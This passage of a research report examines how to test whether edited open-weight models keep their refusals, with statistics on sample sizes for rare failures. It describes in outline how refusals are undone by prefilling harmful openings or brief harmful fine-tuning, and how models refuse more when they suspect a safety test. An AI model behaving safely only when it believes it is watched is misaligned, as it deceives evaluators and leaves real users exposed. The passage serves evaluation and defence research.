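Comparing against ordinary requests is a weak test, because a probe that only detected harmful subjects would also pass. A further experiment partly answers this objection, since the probe classed Qwen3-32B's answers as honest despite their harmful subjects when an automated attack made the model comply under a normal safety instruction. But the probes failed on models whose written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers. A value edit might change whether a model's reasoning does so, and a tester would therefore have to validate the probe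 again on the edited model.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

The best-known support for the suspicion that safety training is superficial comes from work on older models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that such training mainly changed how replies begin. Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

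They showed that these openings matter by using base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. GPT-4 judged the replies to 330 harmful instructions.

| Base model | Harmful replies, normal start | Harmful replies, refusal as the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

When a response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", a base model usually went on to refuse, since that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. Training only needs to make the opening likely, and the rest of the refusal follows.

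To see whether released models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions one token at a time. If the released model gives each possible next token a probability p and the base model gives it q, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models make the same prediction. Measured along the text of harmful answers, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The safety training had made these models unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop them from continuing one. When replies started with enough of a harmful answer, the released models continued harmfully more than half the time.

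Fine-tuning could undo the training quickly for the same reason. Qi and colleagues trained the released Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the opening tokens.

An editor's safety examples may well have the same weakness. People who write refusals tend to refuse from the first word, so the examples seldom show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a more recent alternative in which the order of the training examples matters. It reports that this method suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th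 tokens of a reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry an internal signal of harm deep into a harmful reply. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the template markers that normally come before a reply, and it grew stronger as the harmful text got longer. It may show that recognition of harm outlasts the refusal, or it might be a refusal that the markers have triggered again, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at those markers mostly reflect refusal. Either way, a model can have an internal signal against an answer while still writing it.

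None of these experiments used a model that had lost refusals in a value edit and regained them from safety examples. The Llama 2 and Gemma models also answered immediately, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and its edited versions write out their reasoning first, which gives them more text in which to reach a refusal. The results are a reason to measure how durable an edited model's refusals are, but they aren't evidence that those refusals are fragile.

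A tester could briefly fine-tune the original and edited models on the same harmless data and compare their refusals at several points. Some loss would be normal, so the test is whether the edited model loses refusals sooner. This matters even though a determined attacker can remove the refusals from either model, because businesses often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents and could remove shallow refusals by accident without noticing.

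### Models that recognise a test

An edited model might also refuse hazardous requests because they look like a safety test, and help when the same requests seem to come from a real user. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which need not imply anything like human awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) separates this ability from the tendency to use it. A model that can recognize tests may never consider whether a conversation is one or act on the answer.

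There is fairly good evidence that models can tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, on being tested.

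However, models seldom mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open-weight models and found that activations separated test questions from real users' messages with a best score above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. Someone reading a model's answers, or even its reasoning, could therefore miss the effect. But the test questions came from published benchmarks and the real messages from chat logs, so they differed in style and subject as well as purpose, and a probe could have picked up any of those differences.

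Heidari and colleagues also found that the separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, which editors often use to change a model's values. But their fine-tuning was the large-scale training that turns a base model into an assistant. A value edit changes much less and might not have the same effect.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) provide the closest evidence on refusals. They gave Qwen3-32B each of 55 hazardous prompts about 500 times and sorted the responses by what the model's written reasoning contained.

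| What the reasoning mentioned | Responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The differences are large, but they don't prove that recognising a test caused the refusals. Some prompts may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. Weighting each prompt equally narrowed the gap between "no test" and "a test of its safety" from 45 points to 35. The researchers also chose these 55 prompts because they produced the most comments about testing, so the effect on a typical set would probably be smaller. To test causation, they inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect.

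In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) directly adjusted how often three open reasoning models wrote about being tested. On HarmBench requests, they moved Qwen3-32B's rate of such remarks from 13% down to zero and up to 64%. Compliance with HarmBench requests did not change significantly. On harmful tasks that involved tools and realistic data, making Qwen3 less likely to notice a test doubled the share it carried out, but some models complied more when their test awareness was increased. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

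None of these studies tested a value-customized model. An edit could still distort a comparison by changing how often a model recognises a test. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the hazardous requests it treats as safety tests and 35% of the others, roughly as Qwen3-32B did. If the original treats 10% of them as tests and the edited model 40%, the measured refusal rates will be

original: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 35% = 39.5%

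edited: 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 35% = 53%.

The edited model would appear safer, but both models would respond the same way to a real user whose request didn't look like a test.

### Willingness as nothing beyond behaviour

A sceptic can reply that "underlying" adds nothing to "willingness", because a disposition is just what something does under various conditions. Glass is fragile because it breaks when struck, and a glass that no blow could break would not be fragile in some hidden sense. Likewise, a model that would refuse hazardous requests in every language, format and conversation is unwilling in the sense that matters to potential victims, whatever its activations look like. On this view, calling a refusal superficial means only that the model would help in response to some other input, and the remedy is to test more inputs.

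This reply accounts for most of the evidence. A realistic request and an obvious test are different inputs, so a model that treats them differently needs testing with realistic requests. A fake answer is also behaviour, even if current judges can't tell it from a real one. The fine-tuned models in the study by Zhao and colleagues even support the sceptic, because they gave harmful help although their harm signal was intact, and it would be strange to call them unwilling.

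Ease of retraining is harder for the deflationary view to explain. Questioning could not distinguish two models that give the same answers to every possible input, but if their weights differ, the same harmless fine-tuning might destroy the refusals of one and not the other. The sceptic can reasonably include small changes to the weights among the conditions that define a disposition, but this gives up the claim that willingness is only a matter of behaviour across inputs.

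Testers cannot try every input, so even if willingness is only behaviour, they have to predict behaviour they have not observed. Measuring the model's activations might help them do this. Testers need to know whether these measurements predict failures better than the same effort spent on more requests.

An experiment could settle this without any hazardous material. Researchers would train an open-weight model to refuse school biology questions, much as Nikolić and colleagues did, then make perhaps 60 copies and edit the political values of each. They would then give the copies different amounts of refusal training and keep those that refused about 95% of a standard set of biology questions, which would make them equally safe by the usual measure.

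The researchers would next make two predictions about each copy. One would use internal measurements, such as the strength of the signal for forbidden questions and how far into a reply the training suppresses forbidden answers. The other would use the copy's responses to extra questions that require the same resources as those measurements. Finally, they would test every copy with unfamiliar languages, long conversations and disguised requests, and repeat the tests after brief, harmless fine-tuning.

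If the internal measurements were better than the extra questions at predicting which copies answered the unfamiliar questions, examining activations would reveal something that ordinary testing misses. If the extra questions predicted these failures equally well, the deflationary view would be good enough for practical purposes, and testers could concentrate on coverage. The fine-tuning stage tests the harder case, in which copies behaved alike on everything beforehand. If those copies lost their refusals at very different speeds, that would be evidence of a difference that questioning had not found.

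If the researchers tried many internal measurements on only a few dozen copies, some would appear to predict failure by chance, just as Frank's probes appeared to learn random labels. The researchers should choose their measurements using half the copies and test the predictions on the other half. A newly trained refusal of biology questions might also be shallower than a refusal of weapons requests that the original developer trained over several stages. Before anyone relied on the result, an institution with suitable experts would need to repeat the experiment on a few models with real hazardous requests.

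## How many tests it takes to rule out rare failures

Even with good judges, testers can miss rare failures because they see only a limited number of responses. A model that helps with one hazardous request in a thousand will usually pass a test of a few hundred requests without failing once. A test with no failures therefore puts an upper limit on the model's likely failure rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

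### What zero failures can show

If a model gives harmful help with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, it will get through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

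p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, if a model refuses all n test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Drug companies use this rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. Microsoft used 320 requests for MAI-DS-R1, which can bound the failure rate only at about 0.9%, even if the model refuses all of them. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests.

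| Requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate would also refuse them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 98% |
| 320 | 0.9% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The largest public test reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

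The bound for a single subject depends on the number of requests about that subject. If 20 of the 320 requests concern biological weapons, the failure rate on them could still be as high as 14% even if the model refuses all 20. Checking many subjects at once loosens the bound further, because a subject where the model is weak can pass by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem. With 3,000 requests spread evenly over 50 subjects, the bound is about 5% for one subject chosen in advance, but about 11% if it must hold for all 50 together with the same confidence.

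A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of requests, so a tester would then need about 4,700 requests to claim a rate below 0.1%. These formulas are valid only if the number of requests is fixed in advance, so the tester can't keep adding requests until the result looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" bounds, which are wider but stay correct whenever the tester stops.

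The judge may also miss some failures, so a count of zero doesn't mean that none occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they accept a finding of no harm. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

### A small chance over many attempts

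By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a failure rate of 0.1% gives an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts a 63% chance of getting help at least once. After 3,000 attempts the chance is 95%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the failure rate per attempt would have to be about 0.001%, and showing that would take about 300,000 test responses without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites 1993 work by Littlewood and Strigini for the point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials.

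The 63% depends on how failures are spread across requests. One model might answer every hazardous request 0.1% of the time, while another might always answer one request in a thousand and refuse the rest. Both fail 0.1% of the time on average, and a user who tries 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 63% chance of getting help from either model. But a user who repeats a single randomly chosen request 1,000 times has about a 63% chance with the first model and only a 0.1% chance with the second.

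Real models fall between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the randomness) at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). A language model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The range was 5 to 12% with the temperature held at 0, and 13 to 24% with it held at 1.

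These figures probably exaggerate how unstable refusals of weapons requests are. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, while requests with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable than others. The judge also caused some of the changes. For 9 of 154 requests, it gave different labels to identical answers from Qwen2.5.

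Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per request, depending on the temperature, because that is usually enough to find the model's most common label. That label is the wrong measure for catastrophic assistance, because a model that refuses a request 19 times and helps once would count as refusing it. Even if the model refuses all 20 times, its failure rate on that request could still be 14%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which took 100 samples for each combination of prompt and temperature, found failures in every model it tested.

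### Variation between fine-tuned copies

Training adds its own randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction sets, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They ran each training setup with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. This produced 150 fine-tuned versions, including some from runs that trained Llama on its own answers. They tested these versions with 440 unsafe requests on subjects from hate speech and crime to unqualified medical advice.

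In the most extreme case, copies of Llama that differed only in their training seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. Results also varied when a single copy was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One copy produced a reply scolding the user for a hateful request in one run and xenophobic abuse in another.

Training on either instruction set made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the noise did not hide the main effect. But it could hide or look like a change of a few percentage points, and changes that small matter if an edit is supposed to leave refusals unchanged. A tester checking one released model needs to run the tests on it repeatedly. An editor who claims that an editing method preserves refusals also needs to test several models trained with different seeds.

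### Finding no difference and showing there is none

Suppose an edit doubles a model's true failure rate from 2% to 4%, and a tester gives 100 requests to each version. A standard significance test would detect the increase only a little over 10% of the time. Otherwise, the tester could truthfully report "no significant difference", and many readers would take that to mean the edit was harmless.

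*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to treat failing to find a difference as evidence that none exists. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise replication projects that count two non-significant results as a success, since researchers can nearly always get them by making their samples small enough. A publisher who reports only that an edit caused no significant change likewise has an incentive to test less.

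A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the publisher. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, as Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*. Applied to a value edit, the test starts from the assumption that the edited model's failure rate is higher than the original's by at least a margin Δ. The edited model passes only if the data rule that out, which requires

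upper bound of (edited rate − original rate) < Δ.

If p₁ and p₂ are the expected failure rates of the original and edited models, the number of independent requests needed for each model is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (Δ − (p₂ − p₁))².

Here z_α is 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model that is truly no worse, z_β is 0.842. If both models fail 2% of the time and the margin is one percentage point,

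n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0392 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

The following invented results show how the test works.

| Requests per model | Failures, original | Failures, edited | Upper bound on the increase | Worse by less than one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 1.9 points | Not shown |
| 2,400 | 48 | 48 | 0.7 points | Shown |
| 2,400 | 48 | 60 | 1.2 points | Not shown |

Even identical results on 300 requests are not enough. With 48 failures against 60, a standard test would find no significant difference, but the edited model would also fail a non-inferiority test.

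### Choosing the margin

A one-point margin allows a 2% failure rate to rise to 3%, but it also allows a 0.1% rate to rise to 1.1%, eleven times the original. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* therefore recommends deciding beforehand how the margin should change if the original rate differs from the expected one. To keep a 0.1% rate from rising by more than half, the margin must be 0.05 points, which by the same formula takes about 49,000 requests per model. That number is approximate because the formula assumes rates that are not close to 0% or 100%, as *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* cautions.

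*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applied this kind of test to the safety of a model sped up by letting a smaller one draft its text. It used an equivalence test, which checks for differences in both directions, with a margin of three points. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed, and the other two concerned general ability. A three-point margin may be reasonable for ordinary safety benchmarks, but for help with weapons it would allow a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to about 3%.

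Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessness tends to help a treatment pass a non-inferiority trial. If a clinic mixed up its patients so that both groups received the same blend of treatments, the new treatment would look no worse than the old one. Similarly, a tester who accidentally loaded the same model file twice would find no real difference, and a judge that missed most harmful answers would make any difference look smaller. Testers can guard against these errors by including a model they know to be worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that includes such known positives and checks that two samples from the same model show no difference. A test's result for the edited model is uninformative if the test can't distinguish the original from a copy with deliberately weakened refusals.

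Safety can also decline over a series of edits if each version is compared only with the one before it. In medicine, a second drug may be slightly worse than the first and a third slightly worse than the second, even though each passes its own trial. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep". Open-weight models often go through several rounds of editing by different people. Five edits that each add just under one percentage point could raise a failure rate from 2% to nearly 7%, even if every edited model was judged "no worse" than the one before it. Comparing each new version with the original model would prevent this.

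### Giving both models the same requests

The figure of 2,400 assumes that each model receives its own random sample. If both receive the same requests, only those on which they disagree affect the comparison. If d is the share of such requests and the true rates are equal, the required number is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × d / Δ².

If both models fail on 2% of requests and their failures are unrelated, d is 3.92% and the test needs the same 2,400 requests. If half of each model's failures are on requests where the other also fails, d is 2% and the number falls to about 1,240. If three-quarters are shared, it falls to about 620. An edited model is closely related to its original, so their failures probably overlap a good deal, but the tester won't know how much until they run a pilot test.

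Measurements of fine-tuned models suggest that the savings from pairing vary widely. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which tested ability instead of safety, pairing reduced standard errors to between 18% and 91% of their unpaired size. Because the number of requests needed depends on the square of the standard error, pairing would save between 17% and 97% of the requests.

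But pairing doesn't make a small test precise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on and off, using about 1,635 pairs of responses. On one safety measure the difference was 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 7.0. That is good evidence of a difference, but an equally wide interval centered on zero would not rule out a one-point increase. On another measure, one method gave an interval just above zero, while an exact test gave p = 0.0535, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A tester who chose the method after seeing both results could report the more convenient one.

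### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each request. A single response shows only whether the model failed that time, but the model's probability of giving a harmful response can be high or low even when it refuses. The researchers estimate this probability, p, for each request and convert it to a score:

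ψ = −log(−log p).

They found that, among the most dangerous requests, the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test of, say, 1,000 requests and extend it to a larger number of requests.

| Number of requests | Probability of harm from the most dangerous one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
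| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures. Yet according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 requests is likely to succeed about once in 60 attempts. Two models with no observed failures could also have lines with different slopes, which comparing their refusal rates would not reveal.

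Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with computer-generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72% of forecasts fell within that wide margin, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

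Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A tester can calculate this directly from a model's predictions, which anyone can obtain if the weights are open, without generating thousands of responses. But the tester must already have the harmful sentence, and a model can convey the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

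### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that the test requests are independent and represent the requests people will make. Near-duplicates violate the first assumption. Suppose a set of 320 requests consists of 40 questions, each worded in eight ways. If the model treats all eight wordings alike, the tester has only 40 independent results, and the bound is about 7% rather than 0.9%. Repeated sampling causes the same problem. Thirty responses to each of 100 requests make 3,000 responses, but the bound could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, depending on how consistently the model treats each request.

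*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that group related results together. According to *evalci* (2026), these standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If they were three times as large, 2,700 responses would give a tester about as much information as 300 independent ones.

Frank's test of political discrimination in 46 models shows how misleading a small test set can be. He compared how often each model censored questions sensitive to the Chinese government with how often it censored matching questions about Western countries. For Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 88 percentage points with 8 questions of each kind, but 9 points with 32 of each kind. Frank attributes such changes to noise, since one changed answer out of eight moves the result by 12.5 points.

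But such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If Kimi-K2 censored only about 9% of the sensitive questions, the chance that it would censor at least seven of eight randomly chosen ones would be less than one in a million. The first eight questions were probably not typical of the larger set, or something else about the test had changed. If they were atypical, testing more questions of the same kind would only have narrowed the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

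Adaptive users break both assumptions. They work out what triggered each refusal and change the next request accordingly, so their attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed set. Their chance of success may rise with each attempt, which would make the 63% too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts cover only users who don't adapt and requests drawn from the same source as the test.

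### Whether any sample is enough

Sceptics doubt that sampling can ever support a claim about catastrophic requests. If society can tolerate only one failure in a million, a tester would need three million clean responses, all judged correctly. Sceptics also object that a failure rate has no meaning without a population of requests, and nobody has a list of what future attackers will ask. Attackers also choose requests because they are likely to work.

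Defenders of sampling reply that a limited claim is still useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends reporting the upper bound on the failure rate even when a test is too small to certify a model as safe. A bound of 0.1% on a published set of requests would rule out the large drops in refusal that careless fine-tuning often causes. Defenders can also point out that comparing an edited model with its original doesn't require a perfect sample of future misuse, since both models receive the same requests. However, the edit may have caused damage that those requests don't reveal.

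The sceptics seem to be right that tests can't show that a model's failure rate is very low, and the defenders seem to be right that tests can detect moderate changes between two models. They still disagree, mostly about whether failures too rare to appear in a test follow the pattern of those that do appear. Jones and colleagues found that they often do when the number of requests grows up to a thousandfold, but only for requests from the same source.

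Researchers could test this with models trained to refuse a harmless subject. They would train some of the models to fail on rare, known kinds of request. Testers who didn't know which models these were would then publish a bound and a forecast for each model from 1,000 requests. Next, the researchers would run a million more requests from the same source, while a separate team tried to get answers by adapting its requests to the refusals. If the forecasts failed on the million requests, extrapolation from small tests would be unreliable even under favourable conditions. If the forecasts held there but the adaptive team succeeded far more often than predicted, larger samples would not solve the problem, and testers would do better to look for requests that resemble real attacks.
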